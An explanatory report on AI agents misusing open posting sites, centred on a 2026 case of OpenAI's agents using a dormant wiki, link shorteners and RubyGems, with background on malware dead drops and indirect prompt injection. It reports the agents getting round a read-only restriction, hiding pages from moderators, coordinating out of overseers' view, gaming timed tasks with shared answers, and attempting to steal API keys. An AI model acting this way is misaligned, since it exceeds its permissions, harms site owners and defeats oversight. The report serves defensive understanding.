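# AI agents on public web forums: how they misuse open posting sites, how to limit it, and who is liable

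## Open posting sites, AI agents and the people responsible for them

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used a nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki called DseWiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), citing independent researchers, reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. The wiki had received about 20 in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode in September, after Reuters had reported it.

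DseWiki accepts edits from the public, as Wikipedia does, so the agents did not need to break in. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters judged that the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

### Sites that let strangers publish

An open posting site lets strangers publish text or links with little or no prior checking. On a wiki, visitors can edit the pages, and the software usually keeps earlier versions so that someone can undo a bad change. A forum sorts messages into threads, and a comment section puts them below an article or blog post. Paste sites such as Pastebin store a block of plain text and return a web address for it; programmers use them to share code and error messages. A link shortener returns a short address that forwards visitors to a longer one. Package registries, such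 as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, hold bundles of code for other programmers to download, and the uploader writes each bundle's name, description and files.

Many of these sites accept posts from people without an account, for reasons that made sense when the sites were set up. Early wikis did so because their owners thought undoing vandalism would be less of a problem than losing corrections from readers who would never register just to fix a mistake. On a paste site, signing up would take longer than pasting the text. Accounts also make work for the owner, who has to store passwords and email addresses, help people who are locked out, and comply with data protection law. Some forums allow guests because their members ask about illness or debt and would rather not give a name. Many old sites are open only because the software allowed guest posts by default and nobody has changed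 the setting. Package registries generally require an account, but a stranger can open one in minutes and publish without anyone reading the upload first, so they belong in the same group.

The sites where investigators found traces of agents in 2026 give an idea of who owns open posting sites. Most investigators who spoke to Satter and Seetharaman identified a core set of wikis, text storage sites and link shorteners, with the link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Outside that core set were two Polish tech workers' personal websites and a hobbyist's two-decade-old site about text editing software. A Massachusetts high school teacher had set up one of the wikis in 2008 for an advanced chemistry course, and agents edited it close to 30 times between May and July, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites,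 researchers say*. A teacher is unlikely to be watching an eighteen-year-old wiki for even this small number of agent edits.

A site owner can also leave a page open to posting by accident. Vanderbilt had a public page of usage statistics, and the agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, with requests that wrote their own database queries and one person's access key into a log that anybody could read. Any part of a site that publicly displays what visitors send can be used to publish, including fields the owner considers routine record-keeping.

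### How an AI agent differs from a scripted bot

Automated posting is much older than language models. A scripted bot follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. For example, it might open a web page, put one of 200 advertisements in a text box, press the button, wait ten seconds and start again. If the site owner renames the box, the bot fails until the programmer rewrites it. A careful programmer adds fallbacks, but only for the obstacles they foresaw.

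An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as opening pages and submitting text, to complete a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes agents as systems for pursuing goals that users often state in natural language. The surrounding software gives the model a task in ordinary language and a list of tools, such as a web browser. The model outputs a next step ("open this page"), the software carries it out and returns the page's text, and the model uses that text to choose another step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or somebody stops it. Nobody scripts the steps in advance, and two runs of the same task can take different routes.

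Definitions vary, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, concedes that there is no consensus on one. The most practical test comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, who documented 30 widely used agents and had to decide what to let in. They required four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that the system does most of the task alone and turns to a person only for critical decisions;
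- goal complexity, which in practice meant at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions;
- interaction with its environment, which required the ability to write to a computer and to choose among tools;
- generality, the capacity to handle vague instructions and new tasks.

A spam script has only the third of these, and only in a crude form. Some systems fall between scripts and agents. IMDA notes that most agents in companies are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some freedom to decide, and a spammer can have a language model write the advertisements while a script does the rest.

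For a site owner, the third property matters most. IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself what to do with them. An agent with permission only to read pages ought to be harmless to a forum, however much it decides for itself. But an agent that controls an ordinary browser can scroll, click and type as a person does, so it can fill in any comment form that a person can.

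OpenAI has not explained publicly why its agents wrote on other people's sites. The researchers who found the activity think the company probably gave the agents hard research questions and let them read the web but not post to it. They think the agents then probably got around this limit by exploiting quirks in older wikis that accept edits through a non-standard command. If so, the restriction blocked the usual way of posting but left an unusual one open. It would have stopped a scripted bot unless the bot's programmer had known about the quirks.

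Nolan reports that when DseWiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround, with a backup page for the other agents to find. A script would normally keep posting to no effect after its target page was deleted. Site owners therefore need to reconsider their spam countermeasures, many of which assume an opponent that does not react until its programmer intervenes.

Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing human-like intentions to the software, and it is sensible to read such words that way in any account of what agents did. Site owners often call every automated visitor a bot, including agents. Wikipedia allows bots, including agents, to edit if someone discloses them and community editors approve them. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, explains this rule in a report on OpenAI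 agents that tried to edit there without disclosure or approval.

### The four parties

The developer is the company that built the underlying model. The agent operator is the person or organisation that starts agents and can stop them. The site owner runs the forum, wiki or other site where the posts appear. The user is whoever gave the agent its task.

The developer decides how to train the model and whom to sell access to. The agent operator picks the tools, decides how many copies run at once, and may or may not keep logs. The site owner sets the rules for posting and can delete posts. The user controls little beyond the wording of the task, and often doesn't know which websites the agent will visit to complete it.

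One party can hold several of these roles. For example, a hypothetical company called Brightwell trains a language model. To test how well the model does research, Brightwell's staff start 400 agents and give each a list of questions about old rainfall records. Some of the agents leave notes for one another on a forum for amateur weather watchers, which a retired surveyor runs. Brightwell is both the developer and the agent operator, its staff are the users, and the surveyor is the site owner.

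A month later a hobbyist named Ines pays Brightwell a few dollars for access to the same model, installs free agent software on a home computer, asks it to collect rainfall figures and leaves it running overnight. By morning the agent has posted forty messages on the same forum, and to the surveyor this looks much like the first incident. Brightwell is still the developer, but Ines is now both the agent operator and the user. Brightwell could cut off her access to the model, but it did not start her agent and may not know it exists.

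Many real people are in Ines's position. OpenClaw, agent software that people can install on their own machines, became popular in 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links it to several security concerns. Commercial products also split the roles. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so the firm that sells an agent is often a customer of the firm that built the model. When such a product runs on the seller's servers, both the seller and the customer can usually stop the agent. The seller is the better candidate for agent operator, because it chose the tools and holds the logs, and the customer is the user.

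Public bodies can also be agent operators, able to stop an agent even when another organization built the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running cyber evaluations on OpenAI's models when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. By OpenAI's account, AISI stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

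Singapore's framework asks organisations to allocate responsibility among developers, deployers, operators and end users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). The May 2026 version also separates platform providers from those who build applications on the platforms. These distinctions help a company draft contracts with its suppliers. But everyone listed is on the agent's side of the transaction, as is natural in guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The list omits the surveyor with the weather forum, who has probably never dealt with any of these parties.

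More than one person can be involved on the website's side, too. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides hosting space and software for six of the affected wikis. He hosts DseWiki, for example, but someone else runs it and is the site owner. This difference can affect who holds the server logs or has the power to shut a site down.

### Who caused it, who could have prevented it, who must pay

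Leitner told Satter and Seetharaman that responsibility lies "with the people and organizations behind it" and not with a supposedly moral machine. That is right as an answer to anyone inclined to blame the software. But "responsibility" can refer to three separate questions, so the answer leaves open which people are responsible and for what.

Who caused the posts is a question of fact about whose agents submitted them, and the answer does not depend on what anyone wanted. Brightwell caused the notes on the weather forum even if no employee asked for them or knew of them. The evidence may not show whose agents they were. OpenAI has acknowledged the activity on DseWiki, but volunteers who could read the agents' posts had not traced most of the other sites they found to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

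Usually, several parties could have prevented the posts. Brightwell could have blocked its agents from sending anything to outside sites, or had someone watch the traffic. Ines could have stayed up. The surveyor could have required accounts, but would have lost the passers-by who report a hailstorm once and never return. Deciding who should have acted therefore also means comparing the burden of each precaution and what each party knew. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI, so a site owner lacks the simplest ground for refusing them. The researchers' index covers only public products, so it cannot show how companies label the agents they run in internal tests. In its complaint about OpenAI, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, asked the company to accept a responsibility to monitor and prevent such activity.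 It also said AI systems should at least operate so that website owners "can easily identify, and choose how they interact with our services", as Greig quotes it.

The law decides who must pay, and its answer need not follow from the answers to the other two questions. Ines caused forty posts but may have no money, and Brightwell, which does, did not run her agent. A statute may shield one party even if it could have prevented the harm, or hold another liable without any fault. In 2026, site owners had to deal with the damage before any court had considered who should pay. The person who runs DseWiki spent hours cleaning up, and Wikimedia's staff and volunteers had to investigate and check edits. At a Senate hearing that autumn, members of both parties floated the idea of making AI companies liable for the damage their agents cause.

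Even then, a claim for compensation would again depend on what caused the harm. Wikimedia found that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests to its services, and said that these had potentially contributed to a partial outage in May. An engineer can act on a possible cause, but anyone seeking compensation for the outage would have to show how much of it those requests caused.

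## How automated programs use a public page to pass messages

Two programs with no direct connection can communicate if one writes on a web page and the other reads it. Spies did the same with dead drops, hiding places such as a hollow tree where one person left a package and another collected it later, so nobody saw the two together. Criminals and state-backed hackers have used public websites this way for more than a decade. The AI agents that wrote on DseWiki in 2026 did too, apparently without anyone telling them to.

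### What a message page needs

To pass messages through a public page, each program must have the page's address or be able to work it out. At least one must be able to write to the page, and the others must be able to read what it wrote. The message must also stay up until they have all read it, which may be the hardest condition to meet on a well-moderated site.

An attacker can meet these conditions with a private server, but renting one leaves a payment trail, and a company that finds its computers contacting an unknown server abroad can block the address. A forum is free to use, and someone else maintains it. Many services open an account for anyone who asks, and MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) notes that using them makes it difficult to trace an operation to the people behind it. MITRE is an American nonprofit that maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that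 security teams use as a common reference.

MITRE's *Web Service* (2017), the main ATT&CK entry on this subject, explains why the traffic looks ordinary. Computers in an office probably visited Google or GitHub before anyone infected them, so further visits don't stand out. These sites also encrypt their connections, so someone monitoring the network can usually see which site a computer contacts, but not which page it opens or what it sends. Blocking the whole site would stop the malware but also interrupt a good deal of the office's work.

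This camouflage depends on the site being popular. Hardly anyone visits DseWiki, a dormant German wiki, and thousands of new edits are conspicuous in its list of recent changes. It suited OpenAI's agents because they could write to it. A browser normally sends one kind of request to fetch a page and another to submit a form. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that OpenAI restricted its agents on the assumption that fetching a page never changes anything on a site. Some wiki software from the early 2000s accepts edits through fetch requests, so a program that may only fetch pages can also save edits.

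Posters can cope with deletion by repeatedly replacing the message, as the Chinese hacking group APT41 did when it frequently updated its posts on two technology forums during one campaign. They can also make spare copies, as an agent on DseWiki did. A third option is to use a public blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, where deletion is practically impossible because no site owner can remove an entry. GlassWorm and the Tsundere botnet, two recent pieces of malware in MITRE's catalogue, look up their servers on public blockchains.

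### Command and control through public sites

A botnet is a group of programs or hijacked computers that one party controls. The controller sends them instructions and receives results through a channel called command and control. ATT&CK distinguishes several ways of running this channel through a public site, by what the page contains and whether the infected computers post replies there.

A dead-drop page holds only the address of the attacker's real control server. According to MITRE's *Web Service: Dead Drop Resolver* (2020), the attacker posts this address, often in disguised form, and infected computers read it and connect to the server. Anyone who takes the malware apart finds only the address of the public page, and the attacker can switch servers by changing the post.

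In one-way communication, the post contains the commands themselves, and the infected computers send their results elsewhere or send none. In two-way communication, they also reply on the site, for example by commenting on a forum, according to MITRE's *Web Service: Bidirectional Communication* (2020). A dead drop might therefore remain on a forum for years as a single odd comment, while a two-way channel would produce a stream of posts.

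In 2014, Reddit hosted one of the best-known dead drops. *New Mac OS X botnet discovered*, from the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, describes iWorm, malware for Apple computers. Each infected Mac calculated a search term from the current date and searched Reddit for it. The results included comments listing the criminals' control servers. These comments appeared under a post that claimed to be about servers for the game Minecraft, where a list of server addresses would have looked natural. Dr.Web counted 17,658 infected machines on September 26, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to Security Affairs' *A new Mac botnet exploits the Reddit platform*. The count relied on internet addresses, so the true number of computers may have been somewhat different.

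Reddit then closed the fake Minecraft section and banned the account behind the list. Without those posts, infected Macs could no longer reach the servers that gave them instructions, according to a news item that Griffith (2014) passed on in *Apple updates Xprotect malware definitions to shut down 'iWorm' Mac botnet*. The malware was still on the computers, and Apple had to update its protection to deal with it. But Reddit had cut off thousands of machines without access to any of them, because they all depended on the same posts.

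Other malware makes its page harder to predict. According to MITRE, one variant of HAMMERTOSS generates a different Twitter account name every day and checks that account for instructions. The controller needs to register the account only on days when there are instructions to send. Deleting an old account doesn't block later instructions, and a moderator can't predict the next account name without analyzing the malware's code.

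In 2017 the security firm ESET found that a malicious Firefox extension used by Turla, a Russian-speaking hacking group, worked out the location of its control server from comments on a particular Instagram post (Infosecurity Magazine, *Turla Uses Instagram in Latest Campaign Wave*). In the sample ESET analysed, the comment was under a photo on Britney Spears's official account. Zarya (2017), in *Britney Spears’ Instagram Is a Secret Testing Ground For Russian Hackers*, writes that the comments looked like spam. The people managing a celebrity's account see a great deal of spam and had no particular reason to examine this comment.

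The technique is still in use. Security firms reported in May 2026 on Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that spread through packages on npm and PyPI. It creates public projects on GitHub and stores the addresses of backup control servers in them. If infected computers lose contact with the main server, they can find these addresses through GitHub's search, much as the Macs searched Reddit twelve years earlier. MITRE also records that the attackers who used data-destroying malware against Poland in 2025 communicated with Dropbox and Pastebin.

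Some malware of this kind now uses language models. LAMEHUG, which Google's threat analysts described in 2025, sends requests to an openly available model through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model writes the commands that collect information from the infected computer. People still set the goal and receive the stolen files on their own server, so they control LAMEHUG even though they no longer write every command.

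### Coordination without a controller

A coordination board is a page where agents leave messages for one another without a central controller. In all the malware cases, a person chose the meeting place, or the rule for finding it, before releasing the program. Nobody has done this for a coordination board, so the agents have to find a common page themselves.

People can sometimes choose the same meeting place without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a city and have no phones may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Economists call such a place a focal point. Copies of one language model should be better than friends at this kind of coordination because they have had the same training. If they also have the same task and restrictions, they will often produce the same idea.

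The way investigators found DseWiki gives some support to this explanation. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) was the first detailed study of the agents' posts there. According to Willison, the researchers were looking for traces of agents when they asked Kimi K3, another company's model, what categories of software a program could write to using only page-fetching requests. Its list included "Forums, bulletin boards, early wikis". When they asked for examples, the second wiki program it named was UseModWiki, the family to which DseWiki's software appears to belong. If an unrelated model can name this software after two questions, OpenAI's agents could probably have found it without special knowledge.

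That still leaves many wikis to choose from. Willison suggests that training may have narrowed the choice. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt tasks many times and adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. If agents that used a certain wiki got better results, later versions of the model could have started out with a tendency to use it. Willison presents this as an open question that OpenAI could answer. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents' ways around access limits became more elaborate between November 2025 and June 2026. They consider this consistent with learning over one or more training runs, but say it doesn't prove it. They are less confident that the earliest activity came from the same agents.

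The agents could benefit from one another's answers. Von Arx and colleagues found that a typical task consisted of five questions in sequence. An agent had plenty of time for the first but might have only 65 seconds for a later one. An agent that had started earlier might already have seen that later question, and Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that later agents sometimes used answers posted by earlier ones. Nolan describes a similar exchange on text-sharing sites, with more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

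It is less clear why an agent would spend time posting an answer it had already found. The wiki researchers could see only what the agents posted, not the reasoning the models produced beforehand, and they left the motive open. Better evidence comes from a board inside OpenAI's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include this reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal store of software packages, and some noticed traces of others installing packages from it. One agent then used the store to ask for help with a task that was impossible.

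Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this board and sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. This shows that agents will help one another at some risk to their own results, even when nobody has set them up as a team. It doesn't show that the wiki agents reasoned the same way, since they had different tasks and Von Arx and colleagues believe they were a separate group.

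A board can also acquire something like a controller after it has started. About ten hours after the first message, an agent joined and went on to organise much of the work. METR estimates that, while active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it.

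Deleting a coordination board therefore has less effect than deletion had on iWorm, because any participant can start a replacement page and the others may find it the same way they found the first. METR notes that another board had existed about five hours before the main one, and that the agents ended up using it far less. A site owner can make the site useless for coordination, but only the agent operator can stop the agents.

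### Posts that agents take as instructions

A forum post can also direct an agent that wasn't looking for messages. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no access to the agent's conversation with its user. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place content where the agent will find it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record.

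This works because a language model receives both its task and the pages it opens as text. Developers train models to treat a page as material to work on, but the model has to infer from wording and context which sentences are instructions, and it can get this wrong. Suppose Ines's agent is collecting rainfall figures from the surveyor's weather forum, where someone has posted a comment telling AI assistants to reply with their user's contact list. If the agent has access to Ines's contacts and takes the comment as part of its task, it will publish them. The attacker has never dealt with Ines, and the surveyor sees only a strange comment and a strange reply.

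*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest measurement so far, from a public competition. The 464 participants tried to plant instructions that would make agents do something harmful. They attacked 13 models in settings where the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met a concealment test specific to that action. Of more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least.

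Even a 0.5% success rate means that one attempt in 200 worked, and an attacker can easily make many. The participants had an advantage over someone posting on a forum, because they could see the agent's whole conversation and adjust their next attempt. But a forum post can reach many agents, and its author doesn't need to know which model each one uses. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on the others too, at rates between 44% and 81%. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training method than on its general capability, so site owners and users shouldn't assume that a more capable agent is safer.

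The survey cites much higher success rates from other tests, above 60% on two benchmarks and 50–80% for widely used coding agents. These figures are not directly comparable, partly because researchers define success differently. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark built around social websites, counts any case in which a model follows a planted instruction, even if the action is neither harmful nor concealed.

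*LivePI* (2026) found that an attack with the same malicious goal can succeed much more often when its text arrives through a channel that the agent's software implicitly treats as a source of instructions. A forum post would not usually be such a channel, but it could become one if a user tells an agent to follow the repair steps in a particular thread.

The user may never find out about a successful injection. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that what agents told their users afterwards depended on whether they went back to the original task. If they did, the final answer could look entirely normal. The study's attack deliberately produced this result on four models. The study covered only single requests, and a user might well notice something in a longer conversation. Ines might still get a correct table of rainfall figures and learn about the leaked contacts from the surveyor.

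A board that agents use to coordinate can also expose them to prompt injection. Anyone who finds the board can add to it, so an agent that takes advice from it is acting on text from strangers. On a forum intended for agents, such as Moltbook, nearly every regular reader is a possible target.

### Relays and storage

A site that fetches other pages on request can act as a relay. The service urlquery.net opens suspicious links for users and publishes a report on each. Cable and colleagues found about 30,000 scans there that may have come from agents, between November 2025 and September 2026. The scanner's records from March 6 show an agent trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally packed a custom program into a web address. When an agent reaches a website through the scanner, the website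 receives only the scanner's visit, so its operator can't easily tell who requested it.

The security firm Asymmetric Security traced OpenAI agents' activity on 55 websites and also found attempts to send requests through third-party services, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). Many forums automatically fetch a preview of any link that a member posts, so their owners may be running a small relay without realizing it.

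Storage is a simpler use of a public page. Malware authors keep parts of their programs on public sites so that the first file to reach a victim can be small and look harmless. For example, MITRE lists DarkTortilla as malware that can download its main component from Pastebin or a similar site. Agents have a different reason to use a public page, since an agent may lose its working files when its run ends, but the page remains for the next agent. The first things agents saved on DseWiki were lists of links useful for their tasks.

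The table below lists the site features each use depends on and how to remove them. It omits rate limits because they slow most of these uses without preventing them, and a dead drop may need only one post. Most of the defences also inconvenience genuine visitors, so an owner would normally choose those that match the misuse found on the site.

| Use | What it needs from the site | Defence that would remove the need |
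|---|---|---|
| Dead-drop page or one-way commands | A post that stays visible where infected computers will look for it | Approve strangers' posts before they appear on pages or in search results |
| Two-way command channel | Posting by programs with no person present | Require an approved account and a check for a human at each post |
| Coordination board | Unattended writing, and pages that later agents can read | Approve new pages and edits before publication; reject edits sent as page-fetching requests |
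| Indirect prompt injection | Strangers' text that visiting agents will read | Approve posts before publication; the agent operator can also require the user's consent before the agent sends anything |
| Relay | A function that fetches any address a visitor supplies | Switch the function off, or restrict it to a list of approved sites |
| Storage | Free space for text or files that remains publicly readable | Keep anonymous uploads private to the uploader's browser session and delete them when it ends |

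## The 2026 case of OpenAI's agents on DseWiki and other sites

DseWiki is the best-documented coordination board, because the agents wrote in public and the researchers who found them released the edits as a dataset. The researchers say the agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it, and that restriction failed. Agents also posted on other sites, from a few notes on a school chemistry wiki to so many packages on a software registry that it stopped new sign-ups for four days.

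### From stored links to a message board

The agents first tried to edit a cluster of German-language wikis on May 11, 2026, according to the technology site tbreak. They also left "test link" edits on a practice page that day, according to Willison's timeline. They first succeeded in editing the German-language wikis on May 24, when they began posting collections of links on DseWiki.

At this stage the agents were mostly using the wiki for storage. A moderator noticed the links on June 2 and removed them as spam. The agents carried on, and during June they began to address one another, pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. Activity rose sharply on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, an average of more than one a minute.

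The moderator was deleting pages by hand each evening and could not keep up. On June 19 an agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order. Agents then gave their backup pages names beginning with ZZZ, so that an alphabetical clean-up would reach them last. They also replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and each time someone restored it.

The edits stopped on June 22. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, and the timing supports this, since a computer with an OpenAI address had first opened the wiki the day before. But a last burst of edits, on a different topic, followed on July 1 and 2. Either another group of agents had found the wiki, or whatever stopped the first group did not apply to every run.

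DseWiki is a German-language wiki that runs on Helmut Leitner's server in Graz, Austria (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*), though news reports usually call it a German website. On September 4, the day the story broke, Leitner posted a notice that editing the wiki, which had been open for 25 years, would now require a password.

### How many edits and pages

Published counts range from about 13,000 to 18,000 edits, mainly because they cover different things. Cornelißen compared four of them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives a fifth, for DseWiki alone. The Reuters figure comes from Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

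| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | Six wikis, May 11 to July 2 | *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* |
| About 17,000 edits | Suspected agent edits on DseWiki | eSecurity Planet |
| More than 15,000 edits | DseWiki | Seetharaman and Satter |
| 14,666 edits | Every wiki in the released dataset | Cornelißen |
| 13,403 edits | DseWiki's share of the released dataset | Cornelißen |

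The two largest figures are consistent, because 17,000 edits on DseWiki leave about 1,000 for the other five wikis, and the released dataset has 1,263 for those wikis. Reuters' "more than 15,000" is also consistent with 17,000. But the dataset contains only 13,403 DseWiki edits that anyone can download and check, about 3,600 fewer than the estimate. A site owner or lawyer who needs a number they can defend should use 13,403.

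Most of the activity fell in the week from June 16, whichever total is right. That week's 13,000 edits were about three-quarters of the larger DseWiki figure and nearly all of the smaller one. An owner who checked the recent changes once a month could have missed the surge until it was over.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names, which the agents gave themselves. This is only a rough guide to how many agents took part, because one agent could sign with several names and two agents could pick the same one. The article also attributes all 18,000 messages to DseWiki, apparently combining the six wikis.

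The agents created roughly 4,584 pages in six weeks, by Cornelißen's count. That is about 1.7 times the 2,640 pages listed on DseWiki's front page, which people had written since 2001. Many of the agents' pages held little more than a few links or an answer. The comparison is therefore a better measure of the clean-up work than of the amount written, because a moderator has to find and delete a short page just like a long one.

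### Why one agent's answer helped the next

The agents' timed research questions asked for single values from statistics portals, such as a wage from US census data or an education figure from the OECD. Some later rounds allowed only 17, 14 or 13 seconds. An agent can hardly open a portal, find the right table and read a value in 13 seconds.

According to Cornelißen, the real trigger for the episode was a design flaw in the task, which repeated questions for later groups. On June 16, for example, one agent posted that a question about Nevada had a 17-second deadline. It gave the answer, 20,369, and the order in which the states appeared (Georgia, Arkansas, Nevada). Twenty minutes later, another agent reported receiving the Nevada question with a 30-second timer and instantly answering 20,369.

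The agents also prepared in other ways for questions they had not yet received. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, they tried to work out the starting value of the random number generator behind the tasks, which would have let them predict later tasks. They also set up regular signals to learn when a run would end.

None of this was related to German programmers, so a site owner can't judge the risk by whether the site holds anything an AI company might want. Giving each group new questions would have made most of the posted answers useless, but only whoever set the tasks could have done that.

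### The other sites

Volunteers kept finding more sites after the first report, according to Axios. By September 9, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18 additional sites between May and July, and Sydney Von Arx's group had counted 23. The software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff had found material on 21. Everyone Satter and Seetharaman interviewed agreed that there were more than ten, although Reuters could not verify each find.

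The wiki researchers also kept a public list. On September 10 it had 30 entries, including DseWiki, which Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, sorted by kind:

- 16 wikis, among them several on Leitner's server, the Massachusetts teacher's chemistry wiki and Uncyclopedia, a parody of Wikipedia;
- nine link shorteners, including TinyURL, is.gd and those of Vanderbilt University, the University of Toronto and the University of New Mexico;
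- three paste services, two of them Polish;
- one package registry, RubyGems;
- one document store, JSON Hero.

Some entries came from people on X, Hacker News and Discord. The list marks these and leaves out finds that the researchers considered uncertain. There are fewer owners or hosts to contact than the thirty entries suggest, since DeGraff counted seven affected wikis on the one Austrian server.

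Vanderbilt University reserves its link shortener for affiliated organisations, which have to request access through a support ticket. But agents created at least 170 short links there, by DeGraff's count, and nobody has explained how they got in. One link from 2011 had received a visit about every other day for fifteen years. On June 18 it received 54,250 visits. Some of these carried queries for the FBI's public crime statistics, because the agents were trying to get around the FBI's request limit.

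The list of 30 soon became an undercount of the organisations affected. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that by September 26, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". Their sites may not all have been used as message boards, because OpenAI also sends notices when agents impair a service's availability, and may send one even when it can't tell whether the data involved was public. Von Arx told Reuters on September 9, "We have no idea how much is out there," and the notices suggest that this caution was justified.

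### The packages on RubyGems

RubyGems distributes code for the programming language Ruby. According to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), agents uploaded their first package there on May 5, six days before the first known attempt to edit a wiki. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12.

On May 12 the registry stopped new sign-ups and described the traffic as an ongoing denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests that overloads a service. A member of its security team wrote of "a major malicious attack". By the next day the flood had ended and the team had removed more than 500 malicious packages. Sign-ups resumed on May 16.

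Security companies named the episode GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose. The packages collected already public material from UK local government websites. One agent had left a comment in the code describing a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs" (Southwark is a London borough, and "exfil" is short for exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data). The material makes more sense as the answer to a research question, because a criminal would have little reason to go to such trouble for documents that anyone can open.

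Besides leaving files behind, the agents got RubyDoc.info, a service that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, to run their code. They also tried to exploit a then-unknown flaw in the RubyGems server to steal users' API keys, the passcodes that let software act on an account. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether this worked. RubyGems patched the flaw more than two months after the attempts.

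Agents published five more packages on May 26 and 27, and another 83 on June 18. The June packages had almost no working content, but their descriptions contained links, mostly to a US Securities and Exchange Commission file listing American counties. The agents were apparently using the registry to store notes, on the same day that they were flooding Vanderbilt's statistics page and DseWiki. Notes in a package registry are worse for Ruby programmers than notes on a dormant wiki, because people install software from the registry.

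OpenAI has acknowledged that the wiki agents were its own. The evidence linking the RubyGems packages to OpenAI is partly that hundreds of package names contain "oai" and partly that there are similarities to the wiki tasks. Willison (2026), discussing the report *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarities more convincing than the names, which seems right because anyone can put "oai" in a package name.

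### What Wikimedia found

The Wikimedia Foundation published its own investigation on October 5. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation says only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. The foundation drew on its own evidence and on work by outside groups, and it found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

Almost all of the agents' edits were tests on practice pages, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. Nobody had asked the community for the approval that bots need. Wikimedia called a few of the edits "potentially malicious". These targeted a tool that fetches details of a source when an editor adds a citation, and Wikimedia believes the agents were trying to use it to fetch data from other sites.

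The agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, as a relay. Other agents used Etherpad for notes about their tasks, but Greig reports that this "did not appear to turn into coordination". The investigation found no coordination on Wikimedia's other sites either.

The agents caused more trouble by reading sites than by writing to them. They made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public search tool for the database of facts behind Wikipedia. That service was partly down for almost 95 hours from May 7 to May 11. At the worst point, half of all outside queries timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old.

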